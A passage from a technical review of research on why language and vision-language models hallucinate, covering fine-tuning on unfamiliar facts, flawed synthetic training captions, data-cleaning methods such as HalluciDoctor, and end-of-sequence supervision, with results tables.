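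Long texts are harder to relabel, since someone has to remove the unfamiliar parts and keep the rest. For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning with a model that scored each text, adding 2 points for every true fact and subtracting 3 for every false one. They trained the scoring model to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. With ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 47% of the facts in biographies and 45% of those in plot summaries were true. With reinforcement learning, these shares rose to 64% and 80%. When prompted about the television programme *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog and its owner Jimmy, but after reinforcement learning it described short films featuring puppets, without inventing a plot.

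These experiments support Schulman's argument more directly than the accuracy losses do, because they change what a model writes when it doesn't know the answer. But they establish the pattern only for questions at the extremes of familiarity. Many real questions are partly familiar, and Kang and colleagues leave open what a model does with those.

### Forgetting old facts

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that accuracy on unrelated questions fell because the model had learned to answer without drawing on its knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found evidence for a different cause. They first reproduced the effect on newer open models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. It did not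 fall when the training set contained only known facts.

The researchers then invented locations and assigned each to a real country. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. After training on a million invented facts, the name-like locations had lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points, and the codes had lowered it by at most 4. If the harm came from a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should have done equal damage. In a test with 10,000 facts, damage increased steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of invented and real places.

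Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a subject's representation $k$ to an answer. When the model learns a new fact, its score for answer $y$ to a question about an old subject changes by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the vectors the model uses to score answer $y$ and the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of such vectors under its current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, but learning the same about a random code hardly affects Milan.

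This is good evidence that the lost accuracy comes mostly from forgetting. It is weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because the model had reliably answered every held-out question before, so the experiment could not detect whether it had started to guess on questions it never knew. The model may both forget and guess, but the accuracy tests mainly measure forgetting.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new ones. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. In PaLM 2, by contrast, the harm came late, as the model learned the Unknown facts. The timing may differ because the fine-tuning set for the small model contained only new people. However, mixing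 in the original people reduced only the final loss of knowledge and not the initial collapse.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found large effects after only three epochs. When all the training facts of one type, such as people's university subjects, were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Keeping some known facts of the same type in the training data reduced the drop. Ending the training with known facts also reduced it, even when they made up only 5% of the data.

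Dang and colleagues traced the damage to attention, which a model uses to weigh the words of its input. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. Accuracy fell by 17 points on tasks worded like the training task but with a different meaning, and by only 7 on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found attention almost unchanged in their model and located the damage in its feed-forward layers, which store facts, so the mechanism remains unsettled.

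### Removing unknown claims from longer answers

A dense caption is more like a long answer than a trivia answer, because it contains many claims and a model may know only some of them. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each answer in 3,468 human-written conversations into separate claims. They asked the base model five questions about each factual claim and sampled two responses to each question. If the base model could not recall a claim consistently, a stronger model rewrote the answer without it, or as a refusal if too little was left.

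They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen 3 4B by asking for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that a fact-checking system could support rose from 36% to 56%. But the model refused 252 of the requests instead of 4, and the total number of supported claims halved. Training on the base model's own unchecked answers brought no improvement.

A further experiment varied only the mix of factual claims. Every training set had the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

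| Known claims in the training answers | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the model whose other training answers avoided unknown claims learned to refuse often. The blind-guess hypothesis predicts this, because the other two sets also trained the model to make confident statements about things it did not know, which worked against the refusals. However, the training answers differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the all-known set and 12.6 in the all-unknown set. The results for the half-known and all-unknown sets were also almost the same, so the effect did not grow steadily with the share of unknown claims.

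### From stored facts to visual details

Gekhman and colleagues study only statements that contradict facts about the world, not those that contradict the input, such as a false line in a summary. Most caption errors contradict the input. A model can store where Benedict is, but it has to read the number of limousines from each image. Names such as "Taj Mahal" are an exception because they depend on stored knowledge, so the text experiments apply to them almost directly.

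Blind guessing should also occur with images. It requires only that some training answers go beyond what the model can work out, and that the model can tell which ones do. The bracketing experiment by Zhai and colleagues suggests that vision-language models can recognize such answers to a useful extent. A captioner's guesses would be better informed than those in the trivia experiment, because even a blurred image shows whether the setting is a driveway or a car park.

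Researchers could run a version of the half-B, half-C experiment on images by changing the number to "three" in captions for groups of cars too blurred for the model to count, and leaving the captions for countable groups alone. If the model copies its unfamiliar examples, it should write "three" more often on new images only when it can't make out the number. If it wrote "three" just as often for cars in plain view, it would have learned something broader than a response to poor visibility.

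Deleting details from training captions may work better than deleting questions from trivia data. A trivia model has to respond to every question, so removing the Unknown ones leaves it with no example of what to do when it lacks the answer. A caption can leave out the limousines, and deleting them from a training caption gives the model an example of doing so, much as "I don't know" does for a trivia question. The drawback is also likely to be similar, because a model that learns to leave out details it is unsure of will sometimes leave out ones it could have got right, which lowers coverage.

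The harm from late memorisation may not carry over to vision-language models. PaLM 2 lost accuracy as it learned the Unknown facts, which took many passes through the same few thousand questions. A vision-language model that sees each caption only a few times has little chance to memorise how many limousines one photo contains. If details the model cannot perceive caused harm only through memorisation, short training would make them safe.

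But a model can guess without memorising. It only has to learn how often captions say "two", "three" or "four" in a given setting, and it can learn that early. In the biography experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the model learned the overall frequency of birthplaces and employers almost at once, long before it learned where any particular person was born. Early stopping may therefore protect stored facts but still leave a captioner guessing. Yanuka and colleagues, who adapted the known/unknown test to images, have epoch-by-epoch evidence on this.

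It is also unclear what training on an unseen detail would overwrite. On Kaplan and colleagues' account, memorising "three" for one car park could push the model towards "three" for a similar one, even if the cars there are easy to count. But captions with visible counts would keep training the skill of counting. The attention results suggest a more general danger, that captions full of unseen details could teach a model to rely less on the image and more on the words it has already written. The model could then make mistakes about large objects in plain view, which guessing alone doesn't explain. Text experiments give conflicting results on whether attention shifts in this way, so settling the question requires comparing how much models trained with and without the unseen details attend to the image.

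## The view that false details in the training data are to blame

Another explanation of hallucination is that models copy mistakes in their training data. In 2023, many open vision-language models learned to describe pictures from text that GPT-4 had written without seeing them. If that text often mentions benches that aren't in the pictures, a model that imitates it well will also mention benches that aren't there.

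The formula for the best imitator shows how far this can go. Suppose the model has perfect vision, so that the visual information $z$ always identifies the scene $s$. The loss is then lowest when

$$p_\theta(x \mid s,c) = q(x \mid s,c)$$

which means that the model writes each word as often as the captioner did for scenes like this one. If GPT-4 added a bench to one in five descriptions of parks that have none, the ideal student does the same, however clearly it sees the empty grass. A sharper encoder wouldn't help, and neither would more captions of the same kind. False details can therefore explain errors about large objects in plain view, which guessing at unseen details can't.

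### How GPT-4 came to invent details

The captions and object boxes that GPT-4 received for LLaVA-Instruct left out many details. A box records where an object is but not its colour or what it is doing. If the boxes around a man and a horse overlap, he could be riding the horse or standing in front of it. GPT-4 had to write a detailed description anyway, so it filled the gaps with what such scenes usually contain. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows a description that mentions "a few traffic lights" that are not in the photo and says people are gathering to fly kites when they are sitting and watching.

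When Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF, they used only the first question of each LLaVA-Instruct conversation for reinforcement learning, so that the model would not have to continue from answers that were already wrong.

Yu and colleagues extended CHAIR from objects to relations and attributes, and calculated the share of sentences with each kind of error. In LLaVA-Instruct, 28.1% of sentences named an absent object, 36.0% gave a wrong relation between objects and 33.7% gave a wrong attribute. The lower rate for objects fits GPT-4's input, since the boxes listed many of the objects but GPT-4 had to infer how they were related and what they looked like. MiniGPT-4, another early open model, was trained on 3,500 descriptions that ChatGPT had revised, and these had similar error rates of 22.6%, 35.6% and 31.6%.

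Yu and colleagues used models, not people, to check the sentences behind these percentages. The object detector Grounding DINO found the objects, and a model called BLIP judged whether relations and attributes matched the image. If the detector overlooked a distant car, a true statement about that car counted as an error, so the 28.1% probably includes some true details that the detector missed. This may be why Zhai and colleagues, who looked at three of the photographs themselves, reached the opposite conclusion and blamed real objects that are hard to see.

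The figures for relations and attributes are even less certain. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) later tested how well models tell correct caption sentences from wrong ones. Given one of each, a BLIP model scored the correct sentence higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those sentences were long and came from newer captioners, and BLIP may do better on the short phrases that Yu and colleagues gave it. Even so, 36.0% is best read as a rough estimate.

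### HalluciDoctor, step by step

Yu and colleagues then built a system, HalluciDoctor, to remove the errors automatically. It relies on the idea that several models will give conflicting answers when asked about something that isn't in the picture.

A program first breaks a description into small claims about objects, attributes and relations, such as "man next to river". ChatGPT writes a question for each claim, in this case about how close the man is to the river. Three vision-language models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) look at the image and answer. A small language model called BEM then scores how well each answer agrees with the original claim, and HalluciDoctor averages the scores:

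$$\text{consistency}(a) = \frac{B(a, b_1) + B(a, b_2) + B(a, b_3)}{3}$$

Here $a$ is the claim, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are the three models' answers, and $B$ is the agreement score. If the three answers about the river score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the average is 0.67 and the claim stays. Claims whose scores average below 0.5 count as hallucinations.

In the last step, ChatGPT deletes the rejected phrases and smooths the sentence, and it is instructed not to replace what it removes. Yu and colleagues gave it an example description of two giraffes on a dirt road with three cars parked behind them. Once the cars are rejected, only the giraffes, the road and a fence remain. Their instructions also told ChatGPT not to write "How many" questions, so the system could not check counts directly.

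The cleaned dataset, LLaVA+, has as many examples as the original, but their average length fell from 96.1 to 87.8 words. The share of sentences that the same detectors flagged fell to 8.3% for absent objects, 20.7% for wrong relations and 17.1% for wrong attributes. People also rated 200 examples from each version. The cleaned examples scored 451 points for accuracy, compared with 371 for the originals, and almost the same for quality (405 and 412). These ratings are better evidence that the system removed real errors, because people are less likely than detectors to mark a small but visible object as absent.

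Yu and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 and another open model, mPLUG-Owl, on either the original or the cleaned data, and had each model describe 500 new photos at similar length. With the cleaned data, the share of sentences that named an absent object fell from 35.0% to 19.6% for MiniGPT-4 and from 32.6% to 22.2% for mPLUG-Owl. Errors in relations and attributes also became less common in both models.

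They also varied the threshold for rejecting a claim. The CHAIR column below averages their six error measures for MiniGPT-4, so it isn't comparable with ordinary CHAIR scores. MME tests perception and reasoning with yes-or-no questions across 14 tasks.

| Claims deleted if they score below | CHAIR (lower is better) | MME (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 21.7 | 1148.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.9 | 1153.2 |
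| 0.3 | 16.1 | 1178.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.8 | 1207.2 |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 1012.9 |
| 0.9 | 13.6 | 739.1 |

Each increase in the threshold up to 0.5 improved both scores. Above 0.5, CHAIR hardly changed and MME fell by 39%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a very high threshold removes almost every claim, including the accurate ones. If cleaning worked only by making captions shorter and plainer, heavier deletion should have kept lowering CHAIR, so it seems to matter which claims are deleted. Yu and colleagues chose 0.5 after seeing these results, which may slightly exaggerate the benefit at that threshold, but this doesn't affect the steady improvement at lower thresholds.

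### Adding counterfactual images

Yu and colleagues noticed that the invented objects were often things that commonly appear with something in the photo. A model that has seen many cars on roads may mention a car when describing an empty road. To weaken such associations, Yu's team inserted objects into scenes where they rarely appear.

They first took an object that GPT-4 had invented, such as a car, and found its most common companion, such as a road. They then scored other objects as possible settings for the car:

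$$S_i = \frac{n^*}{\max(n_i,1)} \times \frac{m_i}{n^*}$$

where $n^*$ is how often cars appear with roads, $n_i$ is how often they appear with object $i$, and $m_i$ is how often object $i$ appears with roads. (Each factor has a limiting value of 1, which doesn't matter here.) The first factor favours rare company for the car, and the second favours company that would still look plausible. Suppose cows appear with roads 200 times and with cars 10 times. Their score is 20. If sofas appear once with each, they score 1, so the car goes into a picture of cows.

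An image generator supplied the car, a language model set its position and size, and a depth check removed unnatural results. The caption gained a sentence saying the image also contained a car. Adding these examples to the cleaned data lowered MiniGPT-4's average CHAIR from 13.8 to 12.0 and raised its MME score to 1,276.

The paper's headline 44.6% reduction in hallucination comes from both cleaning the data and adding new examples. Cleaning alone reduces hallucination by about 37%. The further gain can't come from removing errors, because the new examples only add true statements. It supports the related idea that models learn which objects go together and then rely on those associations instead of the image.

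### What else the cleaning removed

HalluciDoctor can't distinguish false details from true ones that its three checking models fail to perceive. All three have closely related vision, since InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both build on BLIP-2. Yu and colleagues also went on to train MiniGPT-4, so in its case the system was partly removing details that the model being trained couldn't perceive, which is close to what the perception-gap argument recommends.

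In one example, GPT-4 describes a girl reading in a purple living room, with two chairs, three potted plants and a bird "perched near the top of the scene". The cleaned version drops the bird and the positions of the chairs. GPT-4 could have taken the bird's position from a COCO bounding box. If so, the photo probably contains something that an annotator labelled as a bird, perhaps a small ornament, and deleting it would have removed a true but unseen detail.

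If such deletions mattered, the cleaning should have helped MiniGPT-4 more than mPLUG-Owl, which wasn't one of the checkers. It did. Averaged over the three kinds of error, the share of faulty sentences fell by 11.4 points in MiniGPT-4 and by 8.7 in mPLUG-Owl. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from only two models, which also differ in other ways.

The evaluation has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues used models including BLIP-2 and Grounding DINO to add missing labels to the test photos. A student model that had learned to mention only what BLIP-2 can confirm would score well against labels that came partly from BLIP-2. The results are good evidence that some of the deleted text was harmful, but they don't show how much of the deleted text was false.

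### Short answers and negative questions

Other researchers created new training data instead of repairing the old. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, blamed long synthetic answers that describe things absent from the image. They also noted that models had seen almost no questions whose right answer was no. Their dataset of 400,000 examples, LRV-Instruction, addresses both problems.

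GPT-4 still wrote the text, but it had fuller information about each image. Most of the photos came from Visual Genome, where people have described about 21 regions of each picture. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep answers below 30 words and deleted any that were longer. They also had it write three kinds of misleading question. One mentions things that aren't in the image, another gives the wrong attributes to objects that are in the image, and the third changes facts such as names or dates. The correct response is to point out the mistake.

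Fine-tuning on LRV-Instruction raised mPLUG-Owl's MME perception score from 967 to 1,299 and MiniGPT-4's from 616 to 896. In a test that scored ordinary and misleading questions separately, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 62% to 69% on the ordinary questions and from 55% to 78% on the misleading ones, so much of what it learned was evidently to answer no.

This data wasn't especially clean, however. Ten expert annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable. The answers were also shorter and the questions more varied, so it is difficult to credit the improvement to accuracy alone. When Yu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on LRV-Instruction, 24.9% of its sentences named an object that wasn't in the image, fewer than with LLaVA-Instruct (35.0%) but more than with their cleaned version (19.6%). GPT-4, acting as a judge, also rated its descriptions as less detailed.

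*Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) places tighter limits on the model that writes the training data. Its method, CAP2QA, gives GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 only the human captions from COCO, with no bounding boxes, and requires every question and answer to stay within what the captions state. A filter removes leftovers such as references to "the caption". The resulting dataset has about 874,000 question-answer pairs on photos from the same pool that LLaVA-Instruct uses.

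They fine-tuned a small version of InstructBLIP on each dataset and asked both models what objects were in a set of new images. After training on LLaVA-Instruct, 76% of the answers named an absent object, compared with 9% after training on CAP2QA. The CAP2QA model also found more of the objects that were there (32%, compared with 21%), so it didn't improve just by naming fewer things.

The gap is large, but the two datasets differ in much more than accuracy. The average answer has 5.4 words in CAP2QA and 60.7 in LLaVA-Instruct. People writing a one-line caption mention what stands out, so leaving out the boxes also removed details about small objects in the corners of the picture, whether or not those details were true. Cha and colleagues themselves suggest that LLaVA-Instruct may have been too difficult for their models, which is closer to the perception-gap view than to the view that the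 data was wrong.

### Rewriting captions without checking them

If false details were the main cause, adding unsupported text to the training captions should make a model worse. Wang, He and colleagues (2023) came close to trying this, though for a different purpose, in *Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites*.

Wang and colleagues' method, ReCaption, starts with 500 captions from MiniGPT-4's training data. ChatGPT extracts the verbs, nouns and adjectives from each caption, such as "ducks", "right" and "flying", and writes five new captions from those words. ChatGPT can't see the image, and nothing in the process checks what it adds. Wang and colleagues describe the writing step as drawing on ChatGPT's imagination.

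All four models fine-tuned on the rewritten captions improved. On POPE's questions about common objects, LLaVA had answered yes every time and so scored 50%. Its accuracy rose to 61.9%, and MiniGPT-4's rose from 54.2% to 57.7%. On 200 new questions about attributes, actions and relations, LLaVA's score rose from 56.8% to 67.6%. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain these gains, because MiniGPT-4 improved much less when it was fine-tuned on captions that ChatGPT had simply been told to rewrite.

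The imitation formula suggests why the invented details may have done little damage. Each keyword appears in all five versions of a caption, so the model is consistently trained to predict it from the image. The invented details vary between versions, so the model spreads its probability across many alternatives. On this reading, random errors are less harmful than consistent ones, such as inventing a bench in every park.

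POPE may also have missed the damage, because a model that has learned to answer "no" more often can still invent details when it writes a paragraph. Wang and colleagues show examples of better captions but don't measure the error rate in long descriptions, so ReCaption is weak evidence either way.

### Whether models repeat GPT-4's inventions

A model that copies false details should invent the same kinds of object as its teacher. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2024) compared the objects that GPT-4 invented for LRV-Instruction with those that MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl wrongly reported in the same images.

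The objects GPT-4 hallucinated most often were a poor match for the students'. GPT-4's top 20 had 40% in common with MiniGPT-4's and only 20% with mPLUG-Owl's, and its top five had none in common with mPLUG-Owl's. The students also differed from each other. On 2,000 COCO photos, MiniGPT-4 hallucinated clouds and sky most often, while mPLUG-Owl hallucinated people and cars most often.

This seems to count against the view that models copy GPT-4, especially since mPLUG-Owl had trained on LLaVA-Instruct and MiniGPT-4 had not. But the objects GPT-4 invented for LRV-Instruction were meant to mislead, such as a giraffe in a question about an indoor scene. Objects that GPT-4 adds to a description by accident are more likely to fit the scene. A direct test would compare the objects GPT-4 wrongly added to LLaVA-Instruct with those that a model invents after training on it, but Hu and colleagues didn't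 do this.

They did show that tailoring the data to the student helps. For each model, they wrote questions about objects it had wrongly described and about objects that were present. Training on these questions raised MiniGPT-4's average accuracy on POPE from 52.8% to 75.8%, compared with 69.7% after training on LRV-Instruction. The advantage was smaller for mPLUG-Owl, which scored 67.0% with tailored questions and 65.3% with LRV-Instruction. Tailored questions also worked better for MiniGPT-4 when both datasets had the same images and number of examples.

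Their questions used POPE's wording, "Is there a ... in the image?", which probably accounts for some of the gain. Even so, a remedy that depends on the model is hard to explain if the captions are entirely to blame, because a false detail is false for every student model and deleting it should help them all.

### The filtering test in LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues report the clearest result against the false-detail view. They trained a reward model, which scores answers, on 10,000 human choices between two responses. For each choice, annotators first judged which response had fewer hallucinations. The reward model also received the human captions for each COCO photo, so it could detect some errors without relying on its own vision.

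In a preliminary test, they used this model to remove 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data and fine-tuned LLaVA on the rest. Scores on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the general quality of answers, were 81.8, 81.5 and 81.2, compared with 81.0 for the original model. Scores on POPE, MMHal-Bench and MMBench (a multiple-choice test of visual ability) were largely unchanged. If false details were causing most of the hallucinations, and the filter had removed the worst examples, LLaVA should have improved.

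Sun and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that fine-tuning on good examples gives the model no negative feedback, so it never learns to recognise hallucinations in its own output. The other is that their reward model may have been too weak to find the bad examples. The first is difficult to reconcile with HalluciDoctor, where cleaning the data reduced errors without negative feedback. The second is more convincing because they had already seen an earlier reward model miss hallucinations during reinforcement learning.

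The filter also removed whole examples, whereas HalluciDoctor deleted phrases. If 28.1% of sentences name an absent object and the errors are independent, a six-sentence description has an 86% chance of containing at least one. Discarding the worst 70% of such descriptions would still leave many faulty ones. Sun and colleagues don't report the error rate in the data they kept, so their result could mean either that removing false details doesn't help or that the filter left most of them in place.

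In a separate experiment, they added examples based on human annotations, made up of 83,000 yes-or-no questions from the VQA-v2 dataset, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k. The POPE column gives F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

| Data added to LLaVA's | POPE | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 1.3 | 38.7 |
| VQA-v2 | 82.0 | 2.0 | 42.9 |
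| A-OKVQA | 79.8 | 1.1 | 48.5 |
| Flickr30k | 77.6 | 1.5 | 37.8 |
| All three | 82.7 | 1.8 | 52.1 |

Nearly all of the rise on POPE from 76.0 to 82.7 came with VQA-v2, whose questions have the same yes-or-no form as POPE's. Sun and colleagues point to this overlap as a possible reason, so the rise may not show the value of accurate human data. The Flickr30k captions, the only descriptions among the additions, raised the POPE score by just 1.6 points. VQA-v2 also gave the best result on MMHal-Bench, where the questions are open-ended, but that model's LLaVA-Bench score fell from 81.0 to 30.4. The model had probably started to give very short answers, which leave less room for error.

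### How well newer models find false details

A dataset can be cleaned only as well as the checking model can find errors, and the checkers of 2023 were poor by later standards. For HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues had people judge about 104,000 sentences from image captions and prompts used to generate images. They left out sentences that the annotators couldn't judge, for example because an object was too small to recognise. The resulting error rates are therefore a cleaner measure of false details than those Yu and colleagues obtained from detectors.

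The table gives the share of wrong sentences for six of the captioning models. The last two columns show how often a checking model would score a correct sentence above a wrong one from the same captioner, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model that wrote the captions | Wrong sentences | Gemini-3-Pro as checker | GPT-5 as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V's captioner | 26.6% | 85.2% | 85.4% |
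| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% | 83.0% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 80.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.6% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 75.8% | 69.8% |

The first row is for the small model that wrote 1.2 million of the captions in ShareGPT4V. Although it saw the images, more than a quarter of its sentences about these test photos were wrong. Stronger captioners made fewer mistakes, but theirs were harder to find. Gemini-3-Pro did little better than chance at finding mistakes in its own captions, and Saito and colleagues found that checkers tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

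The checkers were worst at directions and counts, and they gave higher scores to sentences near the start of a caption, regardless of whether the sentences were true. In another test, Llama 4 assigned higher probability to the wrong sentences than to the correct ones when the sentences were paired with unrelated photos. The errors sound plausible, so they are hard to catch without looking closely at the image.

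Filtering can still work if the filter is strict. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences that Llama 4 rated most reliable, the error rate in GPT-4o's captions fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. The remaining text is probably plainer as well as more accurate, because the checkers tend to favor opening sentences, which usually give a general overview.

Repairing a caption instead of discarding it requires finding the exact words that are wrong. *DetailVerifyBench* tests this skill. To build it, Wang and colleagues had people correct 1,000 long captions by Gemini-3-Pro. The best model, a large version of Qwen3.5, found only 16% of the wrong tokens, and only 15% of the tokens it marked were wrong. Its F1 score was 0.13 out of 1. Models found misread text more easily than wrong positions, which were the most common error in the set. In the caption for one Mac screenshot, most of the models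 missed a false mention of a Safari icon in the row of applications, where one usually appears.

Planted errors were much easier to detect than real ones. One model altered facts in the corrected captions, and another removed any change it could detect without seeing the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on the remaining changes but 0.12 on real errors. Researchers who test a cleaning method on planted errors are therefore likely to overrate it. Both benchmarks tested models available by early 2026 on deliberately varied or difficult images, so newer models may do better on ordinary photographs.

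### A test that would change only the errors

The experiments that improved on LLaVA-Instruct changed more than the dataset's accuracy. HalluciDoctor cut the average length by 9% and probably removed some true details. LRV-Instruction added negative questions, and CAP2QA reduced long answers to a few words. Shorter training answers also affect when a model learns to stop, which other researchers regard as the real cause of hallucination.

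The captions in *DetailVerifyBench* would allow a cleaner comparison. Annotators corrected factual errors but kept the original sentence structure and vocabulary, so each image has two captions of nearly the same length and detail. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the faulty captions and another on the corrected ones. A set of 1,000 is small, but ReCaption produced measurable changes with 500 images.

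If false details cause most hallucinations, the copy trained on corrected captions should make clearly fewer errors. Under the perception-gap argument, the difference should be smaller, because correcting a detail doesn't make it easier for the student to see. If Gemini-3-Pro wrote "four limousines" and an annotator changed it to "three", a student that can't count them has to guess either way.

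## The view that detailed captions teach a model not to stop

Every training caption ends with an EOS token, so a model learns when to end a description in the same way as it learns which words to use. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) accept that dense captions often include details the model can't see, but argue that the harm comes from weakening the model's tendency to stop. If a caption continues after the model has run out of things it can see, training on it makes the model continue too, and the model fills the extra sentences with guesses.

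Yue and colleagues give an example from LLaVA-Instruct that describes a man on a skateboard in a city park and later adds two benches, one of them further back. A model that can detect the skateboarder but not the benches should end its description before mentioning the benches. Developers don't know where each model should stop for each image, so Yue and colleagues try to protect a tendency to stop that they believe the model already has.

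### How the loss discourages stopping

Before it chooses a token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_{\text{EOS}}$ is the logit of the EOS token and $p_{\text{EOS}}$ is its probability, the slope of the ordinary fine-tuning loss at one position is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{\text{EOS}}} = \begin{cases} p_{\text{EOS}} - 1 & \text{if the caption ends here} \\ p_{\text{EOS}} & \text{if it continues} \end{cases}$$

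Training therefore raises the EOS logit where a caption ends and lowers it everywhere else, most strongly where the model gave EOS a high probability. Suppose the model gives EOS a probability of 0.4 after the sentence about the skateboarder, but the caption goes on to describe the benches. The gradient lowering the EOS logit is then 40 times as large as in the middle of a sentence, where the probability might be 0.01.

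The formula for the ideal imitator supports the same conclusion. The model's probability of stopping at a given point approaches the share of training captions that stop there. If GPT-4 always writes five sentences, the model learns to write five, even when it can make out only enough detail in the image for three.

Yue and colleagues report a sign of this in LLaVA. During the second half of fine-tuning, the probability the model assigned to EOS fell, even at the positions where the training captions end. They didn't repeat the measurement with less detailed captions, so the fall alone doesn't show that detail was the cause.

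### What the decision to stop depends on

To find out what a model uses when it decides to stop, Yue and colleagues analysed LLaVA-1.5, an improved version of LLaVA, on 500 captions from Detail23K. They calculated a saliency score for each link between tokens:

$$I = \left| A \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} \right|$$

$A$ contains the model's attention weights, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. A high score for a link means that changing it would noticeably change the prediction. The researchers then added up the scores for links from the image, from earlier sentences and from the current sentence.

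When the model predicted an ordinary word near the end of a caption, the earlier sentences and the current sentence each accounted for a little over 40% of the total. When it predicted EOS, the earlier sentences' share rose to 58%, while the image and the current sentence each accounted for about 15%. (The published shares for EOS add up to 88%.) The model therefore seems to use the whole description when it determines whether to end it. But the image mattered no more than for an ordinary word, so this analysis doesn't show that the model compares its text with the image.

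Interventions on the model's input give better evidence. The researchers fed the model the training captions and recorded the probability of EOS at the end of each sentence. This probability rose as the caption went on, but length alone could have caused the rise, so they changed what the model could see or read while keeping the text the same length. Adding heavy noise to the image made stopping more likely. Adding a second, random photo made it less likely, as did hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption. Replacing the original photo with a random one had much the same effect as adding one.

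In each case, the model was more likely to stop when less of the visible content was left to describe. Yue and colleagues conclude that the model can judge whether it has described everything it perceives. The results fit that conclusion, but imitation could also produce them. Captioners presumably write less about plain scenes, so a model that copies them will learn to stop sooner when it sees little, as it does in a noisy image.

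The model may also stop too late even when this signal works. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) attribute the hallucinations to the model's reliance on context rather than to length itself, because cropping the image or adding a description to the prompt made hallucinations appear earlier in the response.

### Selective EOS supervision

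The first remedy in *Less is More* changes the loss. Wherever the next token in the training caption is an ordinary word $y$, the model's probability for that word leaves EOS out of the calculation:

$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j \neq \text{EOS}} \exp(z_j)}$$

The loss is unchanged at the end of the caption. Suppose that after the sentence about the skateboarder, the model gives a probability of 0.4 to EOS and 0.3 to the next word, "Additionally". The ordinary loss is $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$. Excluding EOS raises the probability of "Additionally" to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and lowers the loss to 0.69. The model still learns to write "Additionally" if it continues, but the loss no longer penalizes it for giving probability to EOS there.

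Yue and colleagues trained existing models for one more pass through either Detail23K or all of LLaVA-Instruct, then had them describe 500 COCO photos. In the table, recall is the share of objects in the photos that the captions name.

| Model | Further training | Words | Caption-level CHAIR | Object-level CHAIR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 100.6 | 50.0% | 15.4% | 77.1% |
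| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Detail23K | 79.7 | 40.2% | 12.3% | 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 76.2 | 36.8% | 11.3% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | None | 100.9 | 47.2% | 13.0% | 77.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Detail23K | 85.1 | 36.8% | 11.4% | 75.3% |
| LLaVA 7B | None | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA 7B | Detail23K | 39.9 | 27.0% | 13.2% | 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | None | 87.2 | 38.0% | 11.1% | 66.3% |
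| MiniGPT-v2 7B | Detail23K | 62.2 | 27.0% | 9.8% | 66.6% |

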